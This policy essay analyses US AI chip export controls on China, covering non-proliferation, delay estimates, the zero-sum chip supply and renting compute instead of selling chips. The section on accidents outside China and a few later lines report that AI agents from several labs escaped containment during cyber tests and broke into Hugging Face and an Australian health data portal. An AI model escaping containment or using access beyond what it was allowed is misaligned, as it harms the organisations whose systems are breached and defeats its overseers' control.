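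Paul Scharre developed the non-proliferation argument most fully a month later, in CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024). He expected rising costs to keep the most advanced models in a few hands at first, and each capability to spread quickly afterwards as costs fell. He argued that limits on compute would "slow, but not halt" the spread, and would work better with rules on the models themselves, such as export controls on certain trained models. CNAS's press release (2024) nevertheless had a subheading about chips and "geopolitical competition".

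By June 2025, these dangers had become less prominent. The summary of Grunewald and Fist's second smuggling paper mentions neither biological weapons nor cyberattacks. It says that smuggling undermines American attempts to restrict China's access to advanced AI, and takes the reason for restricting that access for granted.

CNAS returned to the dangers of AI as a main subject in November 2025, but with little discussion of chip controls. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) warn of autonomous cyber weapons, of more people knowing how to make biological weapons, and of AI systems that malfunction and cause massive damage. They mention chip controls mainly as a policy that needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation and as a reason for intelligence agencies to share more with BIS. To address the dangers, they recommend government testing of models, protection for whistleblowers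 and plans for responding to incidents. Most of these recommendations concern American companies, which chip controls don't restrain.

CNAS authors argue openly for denial. They also argue for non-proliferation, though outside Scharre's report they mostly treat it as a side benefit. Their case for the controls does not include slowing AI development. Egan and colleagues come close to rejecting that goal in discussing the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training models larger than GPT-4. They write that a halt based on such "early speculative concerns" would have deprived the United States of transformative breakthroughs. They could still support a pause based on better evidence, but their position is far from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal for an international halt.

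### Whether the reason changes with the publisher

Grunewald has written about smuggling for both IAPS, which works on AI policy specifically, and CNAS, which works on national security. The texts don't support the idea that he gave safety reasons at IAPS and competition reasons at CNAS.

The IAPS report that Grunewald wrote with Michael Aird came out on October 4, 2023, twenty days before the CNAS paper. Grunewald and Aird take the controls on China as given and examine how smuggling could undo them. They set the threshold for concern at 25,000 chips a year, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary, because that many could sustain at least one Chinese laboratory. They discuss danger mainly in connection with other buyers. Rogue states and non-state actors might want AI for bioengineering, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and might need relatively few chips if they fine-tuned (further trained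 for their own purpose) a model bought or stolen from the West. Grunewald and Aird hope their recommendations could be building blocks for "AI chip nonproliferation", which they think could matter even if Washington relaxed the controls on China.

The CNAS paper contains the same mix of arguments, but it includes biological, chemical and cyber dangers in its main argument about China, so if anything it focuses more on danger. Fist led the paper, according to CNAS's partner institute, which may explain the difference.

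A larger change occurred at both institutes between 2023 and 2025. The June 2025 paper by Grunewald and Fist, a collaboration between the institutes, presents smuggling as a threat to US national security, and its summary names no particular danger from AI. Writing as an IAPS researcher in *AI Chip Smuggling is the Default, not the Exception*, Grunewald began from the premise that the United States is "serious about outcompeting China in AI". The stated reason therefore varies more with date than with publisher, although four texts with different co-authors are weak evidence.

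The most likely explanation is the audience, since talk of safety had fallen out of favour in Washington by then. Safety campaigners adapted too. The CAIS Action Fund, part of a movement concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, promotes chip security by pointing to smuggling and to Nvidia chips in Chinese military systems. An author can believe both the safety and competition arguments but publish only the one officials are more likely to act on, so a paper's omissions are weak evidence of its author's views.

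### How long the controls delay a capability

Scharre estimated that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. His full report for CNAS gives the growth rates behind this. Algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 25.2 months. Over 60 months,

- better algorithms cut the cost by a factor of 2^(60/8.4) ≈ 141
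- better chips cut it by a factor of 2^(60/25.2) ≈ 5.

Better chips and better algorithms are together projected to cut the cost of reproducing today's AI capability by a factor of about 700 in five years, which is close enough to a thousand given how uncertain the projections are. Chip controls can withhold only the factor of five that comes from better chips. A developer who never gets a better chip can still reproduce today's capability in five years for less than a hundredth of today's cost, as long as improvements in algorithms remain available.

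Scharre also estimated that by 2027 a developer limited to older chips could pay about ten times as much to train a model, if the controls worked perfectly. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, a developer with a fixed budget would make up a tenfold disadvantage in log₂(10) × 8.4 ≈ 28 months. This agrees with his conclusion that restricted developers would reach once-leading capabilities two to three years late. His range for the doubling time, 5.3 to 13 months, gives a delay of about 1.5 to 3.5 years.

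The actual delay for China has been shorter, at about four months for DeepSeek's R1 and nine months in the recent forecast. The calculation from the compute gap gave a lead of less than a year because the controls have been far from perfect and China's stock of chips has kept growing. Scharre's figure is better read as an estimate of how long the controls could delay a country or group without a good supply of chips.

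Chatham House objects that recent advances came from better memory management and synthetic data, not from access to the most advanced chips. This fits Scharre's arithmetic, in which algorithms account for most of the progress, and it is a good reason not to expect the controls to prevent anything permanently. The controls could still cause delay, since a developer with both better methods and better chips would have made the same advances sooner.

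History gives another reason to expect a short delay. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares the present controls with CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. The Soviet Union obtained key technologies, but its economy was bad at absorbing and spreading them, whereas Chinese firms obtain banned technology and innovate with it. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment may hold China back for longer than restrictions on chips. McGuire (2025) told Congress that the equipment restrictions had slowed Chinese progress in advanced chipmaking, despite loopholes and weaker Dutch and Japanese rules.

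### Stolen, copied and open models

Someone who already has a dangerous model doesn't need the chips that trained it. A model's weights are a computer file, so a spy or a hacker can steal them in hours. A competitor can distil the model with far fewer chips than it took to train the original. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and train away some of the safeguards with modest hardware.

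Egan and colleagues write that once a leading model shows a capability, foreign, cheaper or open-weight models reliably follow soon after. They think it would be "virtually impossible" to withdraw an openly released model that could automate catastrophic cyberattacks. Small open tools can already be dangerous. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers used openly available AI tools to redesign toxins, including ricin, so that they got past the screening software of companies that make DNA to order. Microsoft helped develop patches, but some were still incomplete a month later.

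Scharre proposed controlling exports of certain trained models as well. According to Lawfare, American export controls now cover models in addition to chips. Such a rule can stop an American company from sending its weights abroad, but it doesn't prevent theft. It also can't recall weights that a Chinese company has put online.

That last gap matters because the best open-weight models are now Chinese, some months behind the leading American models. This weakens the open-model objection in one respect. Suppose Chinese companies will publish a model with some dangerous skill as soon as they can train one. If chip controls delay that training by six months, they also delay the date on which a terrorist group in any country can download the model. A control aimed at China can then limit proliferation everywhere, but only until the Chinese release or until another developer publishes an equally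 capable model, whichever comes first.

In 2026 Beijing announced draft export controls that Vivek Chilukuri's CNAS commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes as a possible shift away from China's long support for open-weight models. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, dangerous capabilities would probably spread more slowly, and American chip controls would add less to non-proliferation. The controls would still matter for denying advanced AI to the Chinese army, because it could use the unpublished models.

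The number of chips someone has also limits what they can do with a model after getting it. Someone who wants to search millions of lines of code for weaknesses and attack many targets at once may need thousands of copies of the model running for days. But a person who wants advice on growing a virus can ask one copy a few hundred questions, which takes very little compute. Chip controls could therefore reduce the scale of cyberattacks by a country that had stolen the best model, but they would do little about a small group seeking help with a pathogen.

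### What defenders can do with a delay

Delay is useful mainly because the most advanced models show what less advanced ones will soon be able to do. Egan and colleagues want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, to examine American models before release, partly to learn which capabilities a wider range of actors will later have. The government could then strengthen critical infrastructure or expand biodefence before those capabilities spread. Egan and colleagues point out that many of the most important defences are unrelated to AI itself and take time to build.

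AI models can gain dangerous capabilities with little warning. Egan and colleagues cite a test of how well models solve practical problems in virology laboratories. GPT-4 Turbo did better than 43 percent of expert virologists in 2023, and OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent in 2025. Most virologists in a survey had expected no model to beat a top team until after 2030. Planners who relied on that forecast would have started preparing years late. A good score doesn't mean that a novice with the model could make a virus, however, because laboratory work also takes practice and materials.

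Whether a delay of four to nine months is enough depends on the defence. Defenders can often do a lot about cyberattacks in that time. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency ordered civilian federal agencies to disconnect a vulnerable piece of networking software within two days. A nine-month head start with the best model helps defenders a great deal, but only if they use it. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges companies and governments to patch the weaknesses that the newest models reveal, then deploy AI systems that watch continuously for new ones. It also warns that defenders who keep working at human speed will fall behind attackers who use AI.

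Biological defences take longer to put in place because governments have to stockpile equipment, build ways of detecting new outbreaks and change the rules for companies that sell DNA. Egan and colleagues note that an ordinary federal regulation takes two to three years from proposal to final rule. American companies' lead over Chinese ones is too short for that, so biodefence planners can't wait for a leading model to show a dangerous capability and then rely on chip controls to give them enough time.

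The government also has to pay for the preparation. CAISI received only $10 million to $20 million in fiscal year 2025, and Egan and colleagues think it needs $59.2 million a year. Without testing, officials may not learn what the leading models can do until other people have similar ones, and the months gained by the controls would be wasted. The controls also hinder defence, because Chinese hospitals and software companies lose access to chips along with the army. This matters to other countries, since an epidemic that starts in China can spread abroad.

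Non-proliferation is a reasonable argument for chip controls when a defence takes months to deploy and attackers need a lot of compute. The argument is strongest for large-scale cyberattacks and weakest for biological weapons, which CNAS authors mention just as often.

### Accidents outside China

Chip controls on China could not have prevented the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models, which broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Ben Hayum's CNAS report *Sovereign Agents* recounts that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also reported that some of their agents had escaped containment during cyber tests that summer. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions that a rogue OpenAI agent also got into the data portal of Australia's public health system.

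These incidents are evidence of capability as well as carelessness. Autonomous hacking was one of the two dangers that Fist and Grunewald named in 2023, and the clearest examples since then have come from American companies with legal chips. The worry about autonomous cyberattacks is a real safety concern because it still applies when the danger is American, but chip controls on China are the wrong tool for the part of the danger that comes from American companies.

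In reply, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that a race led by authoritarian governments carries a higher risk of catastrophic accidents, because such governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures. If this is right, keeping China behind serves both safety and competition. The American disclosures give the argument some support, since other laboratories could learn from what went wrong. But nobody knows how many similar accidents Chinese companies have had, and disclosing an escape is much less useful than preventing it. The argument also gives no reason to think that whichever country leads will be careful enough.

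Egan and colleagues propose a more direct approach, in which American officials, academics and companies would hold talks with their Chinese counterparts about responding to AI incidents. They cite as a precedent the convention on assistance after nuclear accidents, which the United States and the Soviet Union both signed after Chernobyl. Such talks could reduce harm from accidents in either country, but Beijing may be less willing to hold them while Washington is trying to cut off its supply of AI chips.

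Koonin, writing for the Hoover Institution, doubts that any government can limit frontier AI by itself, because dozens of countries and hundreds of institutions do frontier research, the knowledge is public and compute is for sale. This is right in the long run, for the same reason that chip controls can only delay the spread of capabilities, but it understates what the United States could do for a while. The country has most of the world's AI compute, so a law that slowed American laboratories would slow the most advanced systems until someone else caught up. Export controls have no such direct effect, because they don't restrict what those laboratories train.

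Chip controls can support safety rules that also bind American companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) starts with domestic regulation, which could include risk assessments, approval before training and reports on how data centres use their chips. An international agency would harmonise and monitor these national rules. A "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built on the existing export controls, would back them up, so that export controls would help enforce a common standard of care. The controls that CNAS authors have worked to strengthen instead depend on a buyer's location and ownership, so a Chinese laboratory can't get better access to chips by being more careful.

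## Whether blocking sales to China slows AI or moves chips to American companies

A ban on selling AI chips to China slows AI development worldwide only if nobody else gets the chips. James Sanders, Janet Egan and Rory Madigan argue in CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) that "current chip allocation is zero-sum", so a chip that Nvidia doesn't sell to China goes to an American or allied buyer. If they are right, a ban helps the United States compete by reducing China's compute and adding to its own. But it can't slow AI overall, and it may bring the next dangerous capability slightly closer.

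### Why chips were scarce

In 2024 and 2025, a lack of electricity for data centres most often limited AI companies' growth. By early 2026, the tightest limit was chip supply. An AI chip needs a logic die, which does the calculating, and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron dominate memory.

These companies were slow to expand. Many of the more than 20 significant memory makers of the 1990s later went bankrupt after building too many factories in good years. TSMC and the big memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had already set off the AI boom. A new chip factory takes two to four years to build, so those decisions largely fixed how many chips anyone could make in 2026.

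C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in November 2025 that demand for its advanced chips was about three times what it could produce. TSMC's production lines for 3-nanometre chips, the generation that includes Nvidia's newest, ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025. By the end of the year they were running at or above 100 percent, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance.

A supplier may have reasons to exaggerate a shortage, so rental prices are a useful check. The rent for an old chip normally falls as better ones come out, but in spring 2026 an H100, which dates from 2023, cost more to rent than it had several years earlier.

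Nvidia's response to stalled Chinese sales is the most direct evidence. In March 2026 it reportedly moved TSMC capacity from H200s to its new Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had already ordered. Later that month Jensen Huang said Nvidia was restarting H200 production for China. So the same capacity could serve either market, and Nvidia allocated it based on where it expected to sell.

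### A ban when output is fixed

Suppose factories outside China make a million identical AI chips a year, can't make any more, and have buyers for all of them even without China. Chinese factories make another 100,000. Without a ban, Chinese companies buy 200,000 of the million.

| Who gets the chips | No ban | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| American and allied buyers | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chinese buyers | 300,000 | 100,000 |
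| World total | 1,100,000 | 1,100,000 |

The ban raises the ratio between the two sides from 2.7 to 10 and leaves the world total unchanged. American and allied buyers have 25 percent more compute than they would have had. If compute and efficiency both triple every year, as in the earlier conversion of the compute gap into months, that is worth

ln 1.25 / ln 9 ≈ 0.10 years, or about five weeks.

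The leading laboratories would reach each new capability, including dangerous ones, about five weeks sooner. Some of the extra chips would serve customers, but many would probably go towards developing the next models, since the Carnegie Endowment notes that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research.

### When the chips don't change hands

The example assumes that every chip withheld from China finds another buyer. Georgia Adamson and Tim Fist, who also co-wrote the CNAS smuggling papers, tested that assumption for the H200 in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), published by the Institute for Progress (IFP). They reached different conclusions for chips Nvidia had already made than for new ones.

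Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 finished H200s in stock in late 2025, and few companies wanted them. Sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, because customers preferred the newer Blackwells. If the United States had banned selling these chips to China and nobody else had bought them, the world would have had less compute in use.

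American companies might still have bought the chips at a lower price. H200s in data centres were in heavy use, and the average rent for one rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025. Chinese buyers were reportedly offering $27,000 a chip, which made the stock worth about $19 billion, so Nvidia had a strong reason to find other customers if it couldn't sell to them. Adamson and Fist consider the public evidence of diversion weak and list the questions about orders and prices that BIS would have to ask to settle the matter.

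They find the evidence strong for new chips. Making an H200 for China deprives an American buyer of a chip if both chips need the same input, that input is scarce, and it would otherwise have gone to an American order. Older chips can meet these conditions too. TSMC says nearby generations of its chips share 85 to 90 percent of their tools, and the H200 uses the same memory stacks as the much faster B200, a Blackwell chip. Nvidia reportedly planned to cut production of some gaming cards to free memory for AI chips.

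An H200 needs six of these memory stacks and a B200 needs eight. The memory for 100,000 H200s would therefore be enough for 75,000 B200s. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations a second and an H200 about 1,979 trillion, so for each H200 made for China, American buyers lose

0.75 × 4,500 / 1,979 ≈ 1.7 times as much compute as China gains.

By this calculation, a ban on new H200s would increase the world's compute. However, 1.7 is a maximum that assumes memory is the scarce part and all the freed memory goes into B200s. Adamson and Fist point out that if Nvidia got extra capacity from TSMC to make H200s, that capacity might come from Apple, which would then make fewer iPhones. In that case, a ban would return the capacity to Apple and add nothing to American AI.

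The table shows what withholding 100,000 H200s from China does in each case, measured in H200-equivalents.

| What happens instead | American compute | Chinese compute | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the memory goes into B200s | +170,000 | −100,000 | +70,000 |
| Half the memory goes into B200s | +85,000 | −100,000 | −15,000 |
| The capacity goes into phones | 0 | −100,000 | −100,000 |
| Finished H200s stay in a warehouse | 0 | −100,000 | −100,000 |

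A ban speeds up the growth of the world's compute if more than 1/1.7, or about 59 percent, of the memory goes into B200s, and slows it if less does.

In 2026, Beijing's import restrictions reportedly left about 600,000 H200s unused in Hong Kong during a severe shortage, a situation similar to the warehouse case.

### How much a ban speeds up the leaders

How much sooner would American laboratories have reached their next models if BIS had refused to license the 879,000 chips it approved for China? China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the United States still had 5.3 times as many as China, as it did early that year, it had about 10.6 million.

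If Nvidia had to make all 879,000 chips from scratch, refusing the licences could have freed enough memory to make B200s equivalent to 1.5 million H200s. That would give the United States 14 percent more compute, worth about three weeks. But 700,000 of the chips could have come from stock. If Americans didn't want those, refusing the licences would have freed only the capacity needed to make about 180,000 chips, worth about five days.

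In either case, a ban on H200s would have set China back about two months, assuming Beijing would otherwise have let the chips in. So the ban would have brought dangerous capabilities forward in the United States by much less than it delayed them in China. It is still slightly harmful if all that matters is when the first dangerous system appears, but someone who worries about how many countries have such systems could reasonably accept that harm.

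### If supply grows or Nvidia earns less

Chip output is fixed only for a few years. Chipmakers that expect to sell to China may build more factories, so a lasting ban could leave the world with fewer chips. This is the best remaining argument that export controls slow AI overall.

The effect is probably small for now because Chinese orders are a poor reason to build a factory. Either the American or the Chinese government can cancel them, and both have repeatedly changed their policies. TSMC also checks whether demand is real. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, a transcript of TSMC's October 2026 investor call, Wei said the company sends its own teams to check the progress and power supply of American data centres. TSMC was expanding quickly without relying on Chinese buyers of AI chips. It had nearly 20 factories under construction, was converting older equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, and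 planned to open new 3-nanometre factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan in 2027 and 2028.

A related objection is that American chip companies need Chinese revenue to pay for new products. The technology policy think tank ITIF (2025) argued that the United States couldn't dominate AI if its firms lost access to global markets, and pointed to the $5.5 billion Nvidia expected to lose from the restrictions on its H20 chip. If lower revenue led to less investment, a ban would slow American AI along with Chinese AI.

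The worry that losing sales to China would lead Nvidia to cut research was more serious in 2025 than it is now. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Licensed sales to China brought in $2.4 billion that quarter, about 2 percent of revenue. Nvidia is unlikely to cut research for lack of those sales when it returns more than ten times as much to shareholders. The objection would be stronger if demand elsewhere collapsed, but then the chip shortage would be over too.

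Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) warned that the act would stop chipmakers from getting a fair market price. Before selling advanced chips to China, companies would have had to certify that American buyers came first. The act failed to pass in 2025. Such a rule weakens a seller's bargaining position, because American customers know the seller can't easily turn to a higher bidder in China. But the effect is small when those customers are already competing with one another for every chip.

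BIS included a similar condition in its January 2026 rule, which requires exporters to certify that sales to China won't delay American orders or take up factory capacity that American customers would otherwise use. Sanders, Egan and Madigan doubt that any company could credibly promise this while all AI chips depend on the same scarce inputs. BIS seems to have read the condition loosely, because it licensed the sale of 879,000 chips, about 180,000 more than Nvidia's reported stock.

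### Whether the shortage lasted

CNAS predicted in May that supply would stay tight through at least the end of 2026, and it did. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* that Nvidia and other chipmakers were still short of TSMC's advanced production and packaging capacity. In October, 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large, and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded.

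Nvidia's orders fit this account. Its commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026) reports that after Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips to China, it still forecast record revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter, with no Chinese data-centre sales. That quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would grow only about 4 percent, but Nvidia evidently had other buyers for what it could make.

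The zero-sum argument therefore still applied to new chips in late 2026. It should weaken as the new factories open, although TSMC's customers have underestimated their needs before.

### Exporting to allies

Sanders, Egan and Madigan want the United States to "export aggressively" to countries that strengthen its lead in AI, and to work with allies to relieve the chip shortage. They favour doing the latter through Pax Silica, an American initiative on semiconductor supply chains, which could keep governments from all subsidising the same few bottlenecks while neglecting others.

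This seems to conflict with their main argument, since a chip sent to Abu Dhabi is one fewer for a laboratory in California. They answer that most exported chips go to data centres that American firms build abroad, so American companies still decide how to use them. These companies also need the electricity available at the foreign sites. Without it, power could again become the main constraint, and some chips might go unused.

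In its 2025 report on global compute, CNAS describes an agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. That is more than half the number of older chips that BIS licensed for China. Egan supported the partnership on condition that security measures kept the Emirates from overtaking the United States in compute.

All of this follows from the competition argument. If the aim is to have more compute than China, the United States should withhold chips from China, build as many as possible and place the rest with friendly countries. But someone worried mainly about dangerous capabilities has reason to object to the last two steps. CNAS says that AI companies short of compute cut research and train smaller models, among other things. It treats these as drawbacks, but a deliberate slowdown would involve the same changes. More factories would remove this limit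 on AI companies, and more foreign data centres would give more governments and companies the means to run powerful systems. Some of the chips would also go to the American companies whose agents escaped containment in the summer of 2026.

The best reply is that a chip shortage is a bad way to slow AI because it hurts academic researchers before the leading laboratories. OpenAI can pay higher prices, but a university group studying how models fail may not be able to. Congress gave the National AI Research Resource, which provides computing power to American researchers, $30 million for fiscal year 2026. CNAS calculates that private companies were investing about $23,000 in AI for every dollar of that funding, and wants Congress to provide much more. Chips for academics could improve safety research without adding much to what the leading laboratories can do.

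It also matters who holds the chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that AI will soon be powerful enough for governments to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale, and that the United States and its allies must therefore stay ahead. Anthropic would benefit from having more chips itself, but the danger is real and doesn't depend on an accident. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* adds that a larger share of the world's compute gives the US government more influence over how AI develops. If TSMC will make the chips anyway, someone concerned with safety might well prefer them to be where American law or contracts can restrict their use.

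This is a good argument for sending chips to allies instead of China. It is a weaker argument for exporting aggressively, because influence over a data centre reduces danger only if Washington uses it for that purpose, for example by requiring foreign buyers to report large training runs and admit inspectors. The May 2026 report recommends checks on where chips are, but no conditions on what their owners train. The shortage would be a good time to add such conditions, since buyers who can't get enough chips elsewhere have little choice but to agree.

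## Renting compute to China instead of selling chips

Some CNAS authors have argued that the United States should rent computing power to China instead of selling it chips, because a company that rents out chips can monitor how much customers use them and cut customers off, while a seller has little say over what a buyer does with a chip. Chinese companies already rent a lot of computing power, often in Southeast Asia, and in November 2026 BIS moved to restrict this.

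### How remote access works

A cloud company buys AI chips, puts them in a data centre and rents them out over the internet. Customers upload code and data, run the code on the chips and download the results, which can include the weights of a newly trained model. The company charges by the chip-hour, so it has a record of how many chips each customer used and for how long. It can stop a customer's work at any time by closing the account.

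Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent advanced chips in most of the world. Their foreign subsidiaries had needed a licence to buy these chips since 2023, as Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains, but not to rent them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls renting "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy chips.

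*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes some of the deals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s in 2026, and calculates that this would increase its advanced compute by about 60 percent. That implies China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of its own, but Epoch AI's figures imply about 2 million, which would make the increase about a third. By the earlier conversion from compute to months, renting would shorten the American lead by one and a half to two and a half months, about as much as smuggling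 does.

### What CNAS authors proposed

In May 2023, a joint post by CSET and CNAS researchers, CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud*, advised against a general ban on cloud access for Chinese users. The reasons were mostly practical:

- Because BIS didn't treat cloud computing as an export, it could act only through its authority over "U.S. persons", meaning American citizens, residents and companies. A foreign cloud company could avoid that by taking Americans off its China sales team.
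- American cloud companies would bear most of the cost, because no other country had a similar rule.
- Cloud companies had no duty to find out where their customers were, so BIS could punish them only if it later discovered that they had known.
- Chinese customers might get similar computing power by combining many weaker chips that the controls didn't cover.

The second post in the series considered a narrower ban on Chinese military, security and intelligence users. Congress had given BIS the authority to impose such a ban in December 2022. But CSET thought it nearly impossible to be confident that any Chinese customer was purely commercial. Both posts concluded that controls would probably fail until the government required cloud companies to check who their customers were.

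The October 2023 article in Foreign Policy criticized the chip controls as too blunt and too easy to evade, and suggested cloud computing as a better way to govern AI.

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a way to do this that same month in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Cloud companies would check the identity of anyone who rented more than a certain amount of compute, much as banks check customers who make large transactions. Janet Egan was then a student at Harvard, and Lennart Heim worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Britain.

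In December they applied the idea to export controls. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, advised BIS to stop American cloud companies from renting large amounts of compute to organisations on the Entity List, but to let other Chinese customers continue. They expected American developers to build each new generation of models first, so the US government would learn of any serious dangers before China had similar models. It could then quickly cut off more customers. Tim Fist, by then at CNAS, also favoured checks on large customers. He told Baksh (2023), in *Lawmakers Hear Support for Expanding Authority to Control China’s Access*, that they were worth having "just for getting visibility" into the size of the problem.

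In March 2024, Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues made a broader safety argument in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They proposed that cloud companies help governments enforce AI regulation, including by protecting models from theft and keeping records. This would apply to American developers too, unlike almost everything else CNAS authors have proposed about chips.

By August 2025, Egan was making a competition argument for renting chips to China instead of selling them. President Trump had just announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from selling H20s to China. Egan and Heim replied in RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) that the United States could get most of the benefits of sales by renting, and "permanently maintain its AI chip edge". American cloud companies would keep the chips, check customers for links to the Chinese military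 and shut off access if relations worsened. The United States could negotiate at each rental renewal, whereas a buyer replaces chips only every three or four years. American companies would also earn money both from selling the chips to the cloud company and from renting them out.

### What a cloud company can see

Heim and Egan work through how a cloud company could detect a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which a 2023 executive order by President Biden required developers to report. Suppose that the run lasts 60 days and that each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second but averages 40 percent of that. The customer then needs

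10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 60 × 86,400) ≈ 48,000 chips.

At $5 per chip-hour, the rent comes to about $350 million, and a cloud company would notice a customer spending that much. In 2023, anyone who wanted to rent more than 512 chips usually had to negotiate for them.

The cloud company can probably also distinguish training a model from running one. During training, thousands of chips exchange data almost constantly, but little of it leaves the cluster. A model that serves the public sends a steady stream of answers to many addresses, and its traffic often drops at night. Heim and Egan point out that a cloud company can observe these patterns without reading the customer's code or data.

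A cloud company can't easily learn what a customer's model is for. The customer can declare a purpose, but the company has few ways to check it. Some cloud companies also offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's work. So a cloud company could report that a Chinese customer was training a very large model, but probably not that the model was learning to design pathogens. A specialised model, which may need only tens to hundreds of chips, would attract little attention.

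### How customers can hide

A Chinese customer can rent compute through a shell company, just as smugglers use shell companies to buy chips. Heim and Egan would require customers to name their real owners and senior staff. If a customer lied, the cloud company would still see the size of the training run, but the government wouldn't know who was behind it.

Customers can also split their work between several cloud companies so that each sees only a small part. Heim and Egan suggest that cloud companies use a cryptographic method to compare their lists of large customers, revealing only the names they share. Tan warns that developers could spread even a large training run over several sites. Spreading out the run should slow it, because the chips have to exchange so much data, but it is easy to run copies of a finished model in different places.

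The US government often has no access to the records, which is the more serious problem. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer data centres in other countries because American intelligence agencies can legally collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. The Japanese company that rents chips to Tencent knows how many Tencent is using, but has no general duty to tell the US government.

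*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that American cloud companies have no binding obligation to verify their customers or share what they know with the government. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used A100s and H100s remotely through Amazon. So the visibility that Egan and Heim describe is technically possible, but the United States has mostly not had it.

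Long contracts also weaken their point about renewals. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the new computing capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. These customers would therefore renegotiate less often than a chip owner has to buy new chips. The United States could still order a cloud company to end a contract early if it had the legal authority.

### Renting, selling or neither

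Renting compute to China through a supervised American company is better for both competition and safety than selling it chips. China gets the same computing power for as long as it pays, but the United States keeps the hardware, learns something about how customers use it and can cut off access. Egan has made this comparison most often.

The safety and competition aims conflict when the alternative to renting is to provide no compute at all. While a customer is using it, a rented chip hurts the American competitive position as much as a sold one. Shutting off access doesn't undo the training already done, because developers save copies of a model as they train it. A customer who lost access in the last week of a 60-day run would probably already have a model almost as good as the finished one. Rhodium Group also expects a smaller American lead if large American cloud companies rent to China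 than if the United States restricts remote access.

The safety case for renting is that a ban on it would push Chinese developers towards Huawei chips and smuggled Nvidia chips inside China, where no foreign company could see how the chips were used. In its *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule*, CSET gave this loss of visibility as a reason not to ban American companies from renting to Chinese customers. CSET also thought the 2023 controls had already dealt with the greatest concern, Chinese cloud companies' own data centres abroad.

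But foreign cloud companies see only part of what Chinese developers do. A laboratory that wanted to hide a dangerous model could train it on its own chips in China and rent foreign chips for everything else. Heim and Egan considered a version of this in 2023, in which Chinese developers rent compute for many small jobs to free up chips at home for training. So foreign cloud companies are most likely to learn about projects that nobody is trying to hide. What they learn could still help the US government judge how fast Chinese AI is advancing, or warn a developer that hasn't realised its model is dangerous.

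The case for waiting has also weakened since 2023. Heim and Egan opposed broad restrictions partly because existing models had not yet shown serious national security risks. They wanted the United States to restrict more customers once such risks appeared. In 2026, American models escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' computers, and the best Chinese models were only months behind. By Heim and Egan's standard, the United States now had a good case for restricting more Chinese customers.

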